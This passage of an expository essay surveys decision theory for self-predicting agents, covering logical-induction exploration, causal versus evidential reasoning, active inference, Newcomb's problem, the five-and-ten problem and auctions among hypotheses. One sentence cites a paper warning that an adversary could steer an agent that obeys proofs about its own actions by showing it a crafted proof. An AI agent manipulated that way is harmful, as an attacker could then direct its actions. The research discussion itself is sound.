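Garrabrant ensures the trials happen by adding a rule to the program. If the program gives less than some small probability $\varepsilon$ to going left, it goes left, and likewise for right. The program can no longer be sure that it will go right, because that belief would make it go left. Between the two limits, copying the winning behaviour always raises the probability of left. That probability can settle only at $1-\varepsilon$, since any higher value triggers a trial of going right. Garrabrant concludes that the program ends up behaving like one that works out which action is more likely to win and takes it, apart from the same occasional trials.

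Demski reports a stronger-sounding version of this result, that planning as inference with a logical inductor still maximises expected utility. He explains that requiring the probabilities before and after conditioning to match has the same effect as conditioning on success infinitely many times. This is compatible with the finding that a program can satisfy the requirement while always going right, because conditioning can't raise a probability of zero. Infinite conditioning finds the best action only if that action starts with a probability above zero, which the matching requirement alone doesn't guarantee. In Garrabrant's program, the clause about trials provides that starting probability.

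The claim about expected utility also depends on how success is defined. In Garrabrant's game only winning matters, so the chance of success is the expected utility. With graded outcomes, the claim holds only if success is defined so that its probability rises in proportion to utility, as with $1 - c/10$. Under Levine's exponential definition, infinite conditioning would make the agent choose the risky action every time.

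Under those conditions, Garrabrant's program reaches the best action without ranking its options, as planning as inference seemed to make possible. But it relies on an accurate estimate of which action it took given that it won, and that estimate has to reflect how often each action wins. The program learns this by taking the worse actions from time to time, which can be slow when there are many actions. If the person with the rent to pay had a million possible tickets and had to give each at least probability $\varepsilon$, then $\varepsilon$ could be no more than one in a million, and they could expect to wait about a million rounds before trying the winning ticket.

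## Whether an agent's own action is evidence or an intervention

Garrabrant's program finds the better action because its random trials show what each action causes. An agent that learns by watching others has no such trials. It sees only which outcomes accompany which actions, and those outcomes may have other causes. An active inference agent predicts the outcomes of a plan using $Q(o \mid \pi)$, which is ordinary conditioning. Critics suspect that such an agent will sometimes treat its own action as evidence of an outcome's other causes, though whether it does depends on the rest of its model.

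### Why probabilities alone do not cover actions

Pearl (1994), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, argues that actions are not part of standard probability theory. Given a probability distribution over states of the world, Bayes' rule determines how beliefs should change after any observation, but not how they should change after an action. For example, you should expect a storm if you see a barometer drop, but not if you force the needle down yourself. Someone who conditions on "the barometer is low" makes the same update in both cases.

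Decision theorists often avoid the difficulty by giving each action its own distribution, $P_A$ for action $A$ and $P_B$ for action $B$. Pearl objects that these two distributions don't determine what happens if the agent does both, so the theorist would have to specify a distribution for every combination in advance. Ten on/off switches would require 1,024 distributions.

His alternative is a causal graph, in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The joint distribution is then a product with one factor per variable, giving its probability conditional on its direct causes. An intervention replaces the mechanism that normally determines one variable and leaves the others unchanged. To compute its effect, one deletes the factor for the variable the agent sets and fixes that variable's value in the remaining factors. Forcing the needle down removes the arrow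 from air pressure to barometer but keeps the arrow from air pressure to weather, so the needle's position is no longer evidence about storms.

### A tonic that mostly sick people take

Suppose half of a population is ill. Ill people take a certain tonic with probability 0.9, and healthy people take it with probability 0.1. Among the ill, 30% of those who take it are well a week later, compared with 20% of those who don't. Among the healthy, the figures are 95% and 90%, so the tonic helps both groups.

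With $h$ for a person's health at the start, $t$ for taking the tonic and $r$ for being well a week later (call it recovery), the two operations are

$$P(r \mid t) = \sum_h P(r \mid h,t)\,P(h \mid t) \qquad\qquad P(r \mid do(t)) = \sum_h P(r \mid h,t)\,P(h)$$

The two calculations differ only in the last factor. Conditioning uses the proportion of ill people among those who take the tonic, while intervening uses the proportion in the whole population.

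| | Ill, conditioning | Recovery, conditioning | Ill, intervening | Recovery, intervening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tonic | 0.9 | 0.365 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| No tonic | 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

Someone who treats taking the tonic as evidence about their health will avoid it, whereas someone who treats it as an intervention will take it. Both methods lead to the same choice if the person already knows their own health, since an ill person compares 0.3 with 0.2 either way. Pearl shows that, in general, once you know the direct causes of an action, your predictions are the same whether somebody set the action or you merely observed it.

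The calculation also depends on the direction of causation between the illness and the tonic. If the tonic caused the illness, the records could have the same joint distribution, but taking the tonic would give you a 90% chance of being ill and a 36.5% chance of recovery. You could not distinguish the two cases by collecting more records of the same kind.

### A plan without causes

Torresan and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference for action-unaware agents*, set out the standard generative model. Apart from the parameters that the agent learns, it is

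$$P(o_{1:T}, s_{1:T}, \pi) = P(\pi)\,P(s_1)\prod_{t=2}^{T} P(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, \pi)\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(o_t \mid s_t)$$

The factor $P(\pi)$ isn't conditioned on any hidden state, so no arrow leads from a hidden state into the plan. Intervening on the plan deletes only this factor, so it gives the same predictions as conditioning on the plan. An active inference agent doesn't need a *do* in its notation, because its model already excludes the possibility that a hidden state causes its plan.

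In the tonic example, suppose the agent's health is a hidden state in this model, and its preference distribution gives recovery a probability of 0.9. The agent believes it is 50% likely to be ill whether or not it takes the tonic. If it can always tell whether it has recovered, its expected free energy is 0.27 with the tonic and 0.41 without, so it takes the tonic.

Suppose the designer leaves health out of the model and lets the agent learn recovery rates from other people's records. The plan still has no causes, so the two operations still agree, but both now give a recovery probability of 0.365 with the tonic and 0.83 without it. The expected free energy is 0.84 with the tonic and 0.02 without it, so the agent refuses a medicine that would help it. The two operations always agree when the plan has no causes, but they can agree on a wrong answer.

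*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) describes a general version of this. Causal decision theory ranks actions by intervening on them, and evidential decision theory ranks them by conditioning on them. Averaging over the hidden states turns any model of an environment into one with a single hidden state. The probabilities of all actions and observations stay the same, so an evidential agent behaves as before, but a causal agent now agrees with it even where the two used to differ. The modeller therefore has to decide which uncertainties belong in the hidden state, and the paper describes finding a general principle for this as an open question.

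*Distributional Active Inference* (Akgül, Baykal and colleagues, 2026) does include the *do*-operator explicitly. It defines the prior probability of an action by how well the agent's model would fit the agent's expected observations if an intervention set the action. In the version applied to control problems, the agent's rule for acting again has no causes, so for actions the operator only makes an implicit assumption explicit.

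It has more effect on preferences. Active inference builds goals into the model by substituting the wanted distribution of observations for the predicted one. Akgül and colleagues treat this substitution as an intervention too. Since an intervention cuts a variable off from its causes, the wanted observation then carries no information about the states that would have produced it. (This also removes the optimism about luck that comes from conditioning on success.) The prior for an action $a$ reduces to

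$$P(a) \propto e^{\,E_{Q(o \mid a)}[\log \tilde{P}(o)]}$$

This contains the expected log preference but no information gain. The paper describes the result as a simpler equivalent of the usual objective, though the two can rank plans differently. In the earlier feeding example, expected free energy ranks the plan that feeds the agent 80% of the time above the plan that always feeds it, and this prior reverses that order. The full objective of Akgül and colleagues also rewards variety in the agent's actions, so the agent will still try different actions, but not because it might learn from them.

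### Learning from actions the agent chose itself

Besides judging an action before taking it, an agent has to decide what to conclude from it afterwards. Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, consider a designer who has a suitable expert controller for every environment the agent might face but doesn't know which one it will be. If the agent only had to predict, the best method would be to average the experts' predictions, reweighting them by Bayes' rule after each new symbol. This method fails when the agent produces some of the symbols itself.

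They explain why with a statistician who is modelling a series of numbers. She observes $x_1$, updates her beliefs about the parameter $\theta$, and uses her model to simulate the next number, $x_2$. She would never update on $x_2$, because it came from her own model. But then she learns that the source is waiting for her $x_2$ and will produce $x_3$ in response to it. She can't ignore $x_2$ any more, because she needs it to interpret $x_3$. The correct update is

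$$P(\theta \mid x_1, do(x_2), x_3) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\,P(x_1 \mid \theta)\,P(x_3 \mid x_1,x_2,\theta)$$

Ordinary conditioning would include a further factor, $P(x_2 \mid x_1,\theta)$, and so count her simulated number as evidence about $\theta$. *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (Ortega and Braun, 2009) states more bluntly that it makes no sense "to use one's own actions to do inference". An agent should learn from the effects of its action but draw no conclusion from having taken it.

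Their rule for acting follows from this update. The agent draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs and does what the expert for that environment would do. *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference* (Ortega and Braun, 2013) traces the method to Thompson's 1933 proposal for testing two drugs, in which the share of patients who get each drug equals the current probability that it is the better one. Ortega and Braun had already proved that, under mild assumptions, the agent's behaviour converges to that of the right expert.

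*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows what goes wrong when an agent conditions on its own action as if it were evidence. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The agent has learned from an expert who was always told where the prize was, so in its data the box the expert opened always contained the prize. The agent isn't told, so it picks a box at random. If it conditions on its choice, it becomes certain that the box it picked contains the prize, which the paper calls a self-delusion. Treating the choice as an intervention correctly leaves the probability at one half.

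A second example has five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The agent imitates an expert who chooses the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Ortega and colleagues ran each kind of agent three times for twenty rounds. In two of the three runs, the conditioning agent settled on a wrong machine. In one of these, it pulled the same bad machine nineteen times and won only five times. The intervening agents explored more widely at first, and in the last five rounds of their three runs, they chose the best machine in fourteen of fifteen pulls.

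Three runs can only illustrate the effect, but the arithmetic explains it. The expert pulls the best machine 6 times as often as any other, so when the conditioning agent sees that it pulled a machine, it multiplies the odds that this machine is the best, against any particular rival, by 6. A loss divides those odds by 3, so every losing pull still doubles the odds in favour of the machine that lost. An agent that intervenes leaves out the factor of 6 and only multiplies the odds by 3 after a win or divides them by 3 after a loss.

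The delusion arises only if something hidden from the agent influenced the expert's choices. If the agent can see where the prize is, or if its observations soon reveal the best machine, conditioning on its own actions does little or no harm. Ortega and colleagues think that many practical tasks are like this. For other tasks, recordings of the expert are not enough to train an agent that intervenes, because they don't show why the expert chose each action. One remedy is for the expert to watch the agent and say at each step what the ideal action would have been. The agent then learns to predict the expert's choices without learning to treat its own choices as the expert's.

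Ortega and Braun wrote in 2013 that an agent "cannot be surprised" by actions it has chosen. This is right for an agent that selects its action using only its own beliefs and a random number. People know less about what causes their actions. Someone who notices that they have reached for the tonic three times this morning, without quite deciding to, has learned something about their health. Their action had a hidden cause, and treating it as an intervention would discard that evidence.

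### Agents that have to infer what they did

To treat its own actions as interventions, an agent needs to know which events are its actions. Ortega (2015), in *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality*, compares the division between self and world to a dream in which one mind produces both sides of a conversation and is still surprised by the other person's replies. The brain may separate the two by sending its sensory system a copy of each motor command, called an efference copy. Neuroscientists have suggested that this is why people can't tickle themselves, and Ortega and colleagues see it as the brain's counterpart to marking an action with a *do*.

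Classical active inference does without efference copies. In the reflex account, the commands to the muscles never enter the generative model. Torresan and colleagues carry this idea over to agents that compare plans. Their "action-unaware" agent has to work out from its observations what it has been doing. Each plan covers the whole episode, past and future, and its probability is

$$Q(\pi) \propto e^{-F_\pi - G_\pi}$$

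where $F_\pi$ is the free energy of the observations so far if the agent has been following that plan, and $G_\pi$ is the expected free energy of what remains. An "action-aware" agent remembers its actions, so all its plans share one past and only their futures differ.

The researchers trained ten agents of each kind. The first task was a T-shaped maze with 64 possible plans. The agents did not know at the start what their moves did, and they had 100 episodes to learn to reach the left arm. The action-aware agents all failed in the first six episodes and succeeded consistently from episode 33, apart from a few lapses. The action-unaware agents reached that point at episode 36, after a few more mistakes. The second task was a three-by-three grid with 256 plans, six of them optimal, and 180 episodes. Every action-aware agent reached the goal in episode 37, and every action-unaware agent in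 episode 38. Success rates then dropped, in some episodes to below 50%, and fell further among the action-unaware agents. From about episode 60 the rates mostly stayed above 60%. The two kinds of agent ended up with nearly identical knowledge of what their moves did.

Not knowing their own actions therefore hurt the agents' performance surprisingly little. But the agents could always see which square they were on, and every move had a fixed result, so their observations left little doubt about what they had done. There were also no hidden factors influencing their choices. The experiment tests how well an agent copes without an efference copy, but we can't infer from it how such an agent would do in the example of the frog and the prize.

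In an environment where observations are less informative, the formula could produce a kind of wishful thinking about the past. Suppose an agent in fog has two remaining plans, one starting with a left turn and the other with a right turn, and nothing it has observed distinguishes them. If the expected free energy is 0.1 for the left-turn plan and 2.3 for the right-turn plan, the agent becomes 90% sure that it turned left, because turning left leads somewhere better. This is reasonable if the agent chose its first turn with roughly those probabilities. If a gust of wind turned it, the belief has no support, and an agent that had recorded its own command would know that it had ended up somewhere it never meant to go.

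### Newcomb's problem

Treating a plan as uncaused is harder to defend when something in the world has already responded to a prediction of what the agent will do. In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box contains $1,000 and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A very reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and it put the $1 million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone.

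Everitt and colleagues model the content of the opaque box as a hidden state correlated with the agent's action. If the predictor is right 99% of the time and the agent starts out thinking the box is equally likely to be full or empty, the expected winnings are as follows.

| | Conditioning | Intervening |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Both boxes | $11,000 | $501,000 |

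Evidential decision theory therefore recommends taking only the opaque box ("one-boxing"), while causal decision theory recommends taking both ("two-boxing"). Philosophers disagree about which is right. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey with 931 responses in which 31.4% favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% taking one.

The active inference literature appears to contain no direct treatment of Newcomb's problem, so we have to work out the answer from the standard model. In that model, no arrow leads from the content of the box to the plan, and the agent gives the million the same probability whichever plan it considers. Both plans leave it equally uncertain about its winnings, and both will reveal what was in the box, so the information gain is equal too. Taking both boxes brings an extra $1,000 whether or not the million is there. As long as the agent prefers more money to less, taking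 both boxes has the lower expected free energy, so the agent chooses that plan.

A modeller who wants the other verdict can change the graph, for example by drawing an arrow from the plan to the prediction. With this arrow, an active inference agent takes only the opaque box. Ortega and colleagues similarly note that if the choice in their two-box example came first and determined where the prize was, the agent could learn the prize's location even from an intervention. The arrow from plan to prediction is easy to justify if the agent had already adopted its plan when the predictor examined it, because the plan then caused the prediction in the ordinary sense, but hard to justify if the agent began to consider the choice only after the predictor had filled the boxes.

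The modeller could instead draw the arrow from the content of the box to the plan, as Everitt and colleagues do. This creates a problem for active inference, which calculates a plan's probability from its score. In the example, the arrow implies that the agent will one-box with probability one half, but the scores would make one-boxing almost certain if the agent cares enough about the money. The agent would then have two incompatible forecasts of its own behaviour, and would need to find a fixed point at which they agree.

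### One action as evidence, or a whole plan

Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of evidential reasoning for an agent that makes several decisions in a row. The agent can treat either its next action alone or all the actions it intends to take as evidence about the hidden state. They illustrate the difference with a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats and has unpleasant side effects. Petting a kitten is pleasant and doesn't cause infection, but infected people do it more often. In the longer version, the agent can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may meet a kitten later.

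| Problem | Next action as evidence | Whole plan as evidence | Action as intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| Newcomb, with a contract on offer | Doesn't sign, one box | Doesn't sign, one box | Signs, one box |
| Newcomb, with a chance to look first | Doesn't look, one box | Doesn't look, one box | Indifferent to looking, both boxes |
| Kitten | Doesn't pet it | Doesn't pet it | Pets it |
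| Kitten, with a doctor | Sees the doctor, doesn't pet it | Skips the doctor, doesn't pet it | Sees the doctor, pets it |

The agent that counts its whole plan as evidence skips the doctor because it takes its intention not to pet any kitten it meets as a sign that it is healthy, although it may never meet one. The agent that counts only its next action doesn't draw this conclusion until a kitten is in front of it, so it goes to the doctor first.

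The contract costs $300,000 and commits the agent to paying $2,000 if it takes both boxes. The causal agent buys it if it can sign before the predictor makes the forecast, because signing then affects the forecast. It pays $300,000 to gain a million that an evidential agent gets without paying. Evidential agents do badly when they are offered a look into the opaque box. They refuse even when looking is free, because they know they would take both boxes once they had seen what was inside.

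Everitt and colleagues prove that the split doesn't arise for causal agents, because future interventions provide no evidence about the past. It also doesn't arise in active inference as long as nothing in the model causes the agent's plans. But if a modeller added an arrow from a hidden state to the plan, the standard agent would condition on its whole plan and might skip the doctor. Ngo's belief webs, which he concedes appear to follow evidential decision theory, could make the same mistake.

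The causal agent of Everitt and colleagues also differs from Ortega and Braun's. It treats only the action it is about to take as an intervention, and counts its past actions as evidence. Suppose an agent has taken the tonic and is deciding whether to see a doctor. Everitt's causal agent would conclude that it is 90% likely to be ill, while Ortega and Braun's would stay at 50%. The 90% estimate is right if an unnoticed craving led the agent to take the tonic, and the 50% estimate is right if it tossed a coin, so an agent has to know how it makes its decisions to choose between them.

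Everitt and colleagues judge each theory by how much utility its agents obtain. They conclude that neither is the final answer, since causal agents lose in Newcomb's problem and evidential agents lose in the kitten example. Many defenders of causal decision theory would reject this test. They accept that people who take both boxes end up poorer, but maintain that taking both is rational because whether the million is in the box has been settled before the choice.

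### Conditioning with random trials

The logical-induction agent, which copies what it predicts it did given that it won, uses only conditioning. Demski works out that in Newcomb's problem it takes one box if the predictor is perfect. It takes both if the predictor makes even one mistake in a thousand and the agent knows more than the predictor about what it will do. It takes one box only if the prediction reveals something about its action that it doesn't yet know when it chooses.

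The agent's random trials explain this. Suppose it usually takes one box, but in one round in a thousand a pseudorandom rule makes it take both. A predictor that knows the agent's habits but can't foresee the trials will forecast one box every time and be right 99.9% of the time. In each trial, the agent finds both the million and the $1,000, so it learns that taking both boxes pays better and switches. The predictor then leaves the opaque box empty. The agent now wins nothing when it occasionally tries taking one box, so it keeps taking both and gets $1,000 a round. A perfect predictor foresees the trials as well, so the agent finds the opaque box empty whenever it tries taking both, and it goes on taking one.

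If nothing else predicts an agent's trials of an action, those trials share no causes with the outcome, so conditioning on them gives the same answer as intervening. In the tonic example, if a random rule sometimes makes the agent take the tonic regardless of its health, the agent will recover after 62.5% of those trials and after 55% of the trials in which the rule makes it abstain. Medical researchers randomise drug trials for the same reason. An agent can therefore learn what its actions cause without a causal graph, if it can tolerate the consequences of experimenting and can tell which of its actions were experiments.

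The result is less appealing when the agent faces other agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each do better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Demski concludes that the agent cooperates only with a player whose random trials match its own or correlate with them closely enough. It defects against a player with an identical design but an independent source of randomness. The agent also fails in Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver will rescue a stranded traveller only if the driver foresees that the traveller will pay on reaching town. Once in town, the agent would gain nothing by paying, so a driver who foresees this leaves it in the desert.

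## How an agent can judge actions it expects not to take

Random trials give an agent evidence about actions it would otherwise avoid. Without them it has only its model to go on, and if it predicts its own behaviour, the model may contain almost nothing about those actions. If the agent is certain that it won't take an action $a$, the probability of any outcome given $a$ is undefined. The only constraint on that probability is

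$$P(o \mid a)\,P(a) = P(o,a)$$

and when $P(a)$ is zero, both sides are zero whatever $P(o \mid a)$ is. The joint distribution is then as compatible with the belief that the action leads to a fortune as with the belief that it leads to ruin.

The surer a self-evidencing agent is that it will avoid an action, the less it gains by correcting its beliefs about that action. If an action succeeds 90% of the time but the agent believes it succeeds 10% of the time, this error adds an average of 1.76 nats to the agent's surprise each time it takes the action. The average increase per round is 0.88 nats if the agent takes the action in half of all rounds, 0.0018 nats if it takes the action once in a thousand rounds, and zero if it never does.

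The standard active inference agent does have a definite forecast for every plan it rejects, but it can keep a wrong forecast indefinitely.

### Proving that ten dollars is worse than five

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses the five-and-ten problem to illustrate the difficulty. An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about the money. The agent is a program that can reason about its own source code and the code of its universe, which pays out whichever bill the agent takes.

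The agent spends some time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five, I get $x$, and if I take the ten, I get $y$". It takes the five if it finds one in which $x$ is greater than $y$, and otherwise takes the ten. If the search runs for long enough, the agent takes the five, even though we would expect it to find no such proof.

The explanation is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. It says that if a system can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true", it can also prove $P$. With $\Box$ for "is provable",

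$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

Let $P$ be the statement "if the agent takes the five, it gets \$5, and if it takes the ten, it gets \$0".

1. Suppose $P$ is provable. The agent then finds the proof, sees that 5 is greater than 0, and takes the five.
2. The universe pays \$5, so the first half of $P$ is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the ten. In standard logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, so the second half of $P$ is true as well.
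4. So if $P$ is provable, it is true. The agent can go through steps 1 to 3 itself, which means it can prove this.
5. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove $P$. It does so, and takes the five.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Every step is valid, and $P$ is true because the agent never takes the \$10. Further thought won't reveal a mistake, and neither will experience, since the agent gets the \$5 it expected.

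People also have odd beliefs about actions they won't take. In the version of the essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) website, someone who knows they will take the ten concludes that they would have to be blind to take the five. This absurd belief does no harm because it is about the worse option, whereas the program's is about the better one.

A different search procedure helps only in easy cases. If the agent tries short proofs first and acts on the first one it finds, it takes the ten, because the honest proof is very short. But if the universe paid the same amounts only after a long calculation, the honest proof would have to follow that calculation, while the spurious one could skip it and stay short.

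Making the agent slightly unsure of what it will do doesn't help much either. MIRI's example is an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Its expectations about going right are now well defined, but they describe what happens to an agent with damaged circuits. The agent may therefore keep left because it expects a damaged agent to do badly, without having learned anything about the right path itself.

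### Is picking the maximum to blame?

Ngo thinks that FixDT runs into the five-and-ten problem because it picks the option with the highest expected utility, and he hopes that belief webs can avoid the problem by leaving out that step. The LessWrong post *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* gives a reason to doubt this by describing a simpler agent that can either drink coffee, with a utility of 1, or do something disastrous, with a utility of −100. It chooses the disaster if it can prove that it will, and otherwise drinks coffee. A proof that it will choose the disaster would therefore make it do so, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The agent goes wrong without ever maximizing utility, because it treats a proof about its own action as a reason to act.

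Another agent design, modal updateless decision theory, picks a maximum and takes the ten. The agent looks for proofs of the form "if I take this action, I get that amount", starting with the largest amount, and acts on the first proof it finds. It can't be misled by a spurious proof that the five pays \$10. If it found one, it would take the five and get \$5, making the proof's conclusion false, which sound logic rules out. The design fails on a puzzle called Troll Bridge, where the agent concludes, by another argument from Löb's theorem, that a bridge will collapse if it crosses.

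*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes another remedy, in which the agent is willing to defy a proof that it will take a given action. If the agent would respond to the proof by doing something else, the proof's conclusion would be false, so a sound system can't contain such a proof. The paper warns that an adversary could get an agent that obeys such proofs to do anything by showing it the right one.

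A belief web doesn't search for proofs, so it need not acquire its low expectation in this way. But it could get the same expectation from a bad guess or a misleading record, and we can check whether it would recover. Let $x$ be the web's probability of taking the ten, and suppose it believes that the ten pays nothing and the five pays \$5. It expects to receive

$$V = 0 \cdot x + 5(1-x) = 5 - 5x$$

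A drive towards more money lowers $x$, because $V$ falls as $x$ rises. The web becomes certain that it will take the five, takes it, and receives the \$5 it expected.

Ngo could reply that no evidence constrains the belief about the ten, so the drive should be able to raise it. However, the drive acts through $V$, and a one-dollar rise in the expected value of the ten raises $V$ by only $x$ dollars. The drive's influence on that belief therefore approaches zero as $x$ does.

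A softer choice rule helps because it makes the agent try the ten occasionally. If the agent turns the two expected payments into probabilities with a softmax and a precision of 1, it takes the ten about once in 150 rounds and soon discovers its mistake. With a precision of 4, it would take the ten about once in 485 million rounds. Ngo's diagnosis is therefore mostly wrong, since an agent that doesn't pick the maximum can still fall into the trap, and it stays there if it never tries the alternative.

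### Bets that are refunded before anyone tests them

The same problem arises in markets that guide decisions. Futarchy is a proposal to let prediction markets choose policies. For each policy, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out according to how well it works, and the government adopts the policy whose contracts have the highest price. Trades in the other policies' contracts are cancelled, and the traders get their money back.

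Suppose policy A would score 50 out of 100 and policy B would score 80. A rich trader who dislikes B sells contracts on it until their price falls to 40. The government then adopts A, which cancels the trades on B, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same thing next time with the same money. But a trader who buys contracts on a bad policy until their price reaches 90 loses money, because the government adopts the policy and it scores badly.

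Demski calls this the "futarchy hack" in *FixDT*. It can also happen when the traders are small programs instead of people, as in a logical inductor. If an agent chooses actions by the inductor's estimates, a program that underestimates the value of an action can keep its influence indefinitely. The robot that never ran its motor had the same problem.

### Forced exploration

The usual remedy is forced exploration, in which the agent, like Garrabrant's program, takes every action with at least some small probability. In a repeated five-and-ten problem, an agent that takes the five in one round out of a hundred loses only five cents a round on average, and it keeps getting new evidence about both bills.

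MIRI's essay adds that the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. If it could, it might conclude that the ten pays \$10 in exploration rounds and nothing in ordinary ones. The agent would never test the second belief, because it never takes the ten in an ordinary round.

This unpredictability creates another problem. MIRI imagines an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code, and wants someone who wouldn't steal even if they could get away with it. A theft committed as a random trial might go well for the agent, because the interviewer couldn't foresee it or might forgive a single lapse. But the agent wouldn't get the job if it stole regularly. Exploration teaches the agent what happens when it steals unexpectedly, but it needs to know what happens to agents that steal as a rule.

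Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, object to theories that *require* rational agents to randomise. Such theories often judge an agent by its regret, which is how much more it would have earned by following some other rule in the same rounds. They note that an agent may have to earn less to reduce its regret. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, for example, an agent that always takes only the opaque box gets \$1 million each time, but regrets the \$1,000 it left in the other box. If it always took both boxes, it would get only \$1,000 each time but have no regret, because the opaque box would be empty.

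### Auctions for control

Oesterheld and colleagues propose a theory that doesn't require specifying the reward an untaken option would have given. The agent faces a series of decisions and has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The hypotheses bid for control of the agent, each offering no more than the reward it promises or the money it has. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid, and receives the reward that follows.

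A pessimistic hypothesis can't block an option in this system without losing money. Suppose one hypothesis recommends the ten and bids \$9, while a rival with \$20 recommends the five. The rival has to bid more than \$9 to win. If it bids \$9.50 and receives \$5, it loses \$4.50 each round, so after three rounds it has \$6.50 left and can no longer win. The agent then takes the ten, and the hypothesis that recommended it makes a \$1 profit.

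The formal theory defines a "boundedly rational inductive agent" by two conditions. The first is that the agent's estimates of its own rewards must not be too high on average in the long run. The second concerns any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate. The agent may go on rejecting it only if tests have discredited it, meaning that its record

$$\sum_{t \in M} (r_t - h_t)$$

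falls without limit. Here $M$ is the set of rounds in which the agent tested the hypothesis by doing what it recommended, $r_t$ is the reward, and $h_t$ is what the hypothesis promised.

These conditions solve the repeated five-and-ten problem. The hypothesis "take the ten and get \$10" is correct in every test, so its record stays at zero. The agent can therefore estimate less than \$10 only a finite number of times. Since its estimates mustn't be too high on average, it has to earn about \$10 a round in the long run, so it must take the ten in almost every round.

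Such an agent still explores, but it only has to test hypotheses that predict a higher reward than it expects. It also doesn't need random numbers, so a predictor that can run its program can foresee its tests. Oesterheld and colleagues show that these agents learn to take only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, where random trials could lead the logical-induction agent to take both. They can also learn to cooperate with each other in the prisoner's dilemma, though the theory doesn't guarantee that they will.

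The main drawback is that the agent may take a very long time to behave well, because the theory guarantees good behaviour only in the limit. Each hypothesis gets a small allowance in every round so that even those that start with nothing can eventually bid. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest, as one option, giving hypothesis number $i$ an allowance of $1/(n\,i^2)$ in round $n$. If the reward is 1 for taking the ten and 0.5 for taking the five, a hypothesis must save 0.5 before it can outbid "take the five". If the only hypothesis that recommends the ten is tenth on the list, this takes about $3 \times 10^{21}$ rounds. It takes about 660 rounds if the allowance shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead, but the agent may then overestimate its rewards for longer.

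The agent also aims only at the current round's reward, ignoring any effect on later rounds, and it needs more computing power than the hypotheses it considers. Demski thinks this approach may be the best remedy for untested bets, but he has no specific proposal for combining it with FixDT.

### Is curiosity enough?

Expected free energy already favors plans that would teach the agent something, so an active inference agent might try the ten out of curiosity. Suppose the agent gives probability $\delta$ to the ten paying \$10 and $1-\delta$ to it paying nothing. Let its log preferences, up to a constant, be 2 for \$10, 1 for \$5 and 0 for nothing. If higher scores are better, the score for taking the five is 1, and the score for taking the ten is as follows.

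| Probability that the ten pays, $\delta$ | From preferences | From information gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.21 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The information term lowers the threshold of $\delta$ above which the agent would take the ten from 0.5 to about 0.23. Planning ahead lowers the threshold more. If the agent expects to face the same choice ten times and can react to what it learns, the threshold drops to 0.09 on preferences alone, and to 0.07 with the information term.

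But the information term shrinks as the agent becomes more certain, even if it is certain of something false. An agent with a spurious proof that the ten pays nothing has a $\delta$ of zero, so it expects to learn nothing by trying the ten. Forced exploration makes it try the ten anyway, and in an auction one dissenting hypothesis can be enough to make it do so. The information term can't replace forced exploration or an auction, because it depends on the agent's own doubts.

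### Philosophers on predicting one's own choice

Philosophers have debated whether someone who is still deciding what to do can assign probabilities to their own options. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a theory of decision should contain no such probabilities, and Isaac Levi held that people cannot predict what they will choose while they are deliberating about it. If they are right, a deliberating agent assigns no $P(a)$ to its options, so it never has a $P(a)$ of zero.

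One argument for this view is about betting. We can often measure how strongly people believe something by the bets they would accept. But if someone offers you \$100 for correctly predicting whether you will take the stairs or the lift, you can bet on the stairs and then take them. Your bet shows what you would do for \$100, not what you expected to do before the offer.

Levi's other argument resembles the five-and-ten problem. An agent who is certain that she will choose rationally, and who has worked out which option is best, must be certain that she won't choose any of the others. Levi thought that options she is certain not to choose aren't open to her, so her principles of choice would have nothing left to rule out.

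James Joyce, Wlodek Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek have argued against this view. The betting argument may show only that bets are a poor way to measure this kind of belief, which people do seem to have. For example, while you are choosing between the stairs and the lift, you can be almost certain that you won't leave the building through a window. Joyce adds that a free agent's beliefs about her own acts need not follow from her past behaviour, because making up her mind changes what she will do.

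An active inference agent can't accept Levi's view, because it acts by predicting what it will do. David Velleman's account suits it better. Velleman treats intentions as expectations that bring about their own fulfilment, so when you choose between the stairs and the lift, the evidence doesn't require you to expect one rather than the other. He calls this "epistemic freedom", and a FixDT agent has the same freedom among its fixed points. This freedom explains how an agent can regard the ten as open to it while expecting to take the five, but the agent still needs another source of knowledge about what the ten would pay.

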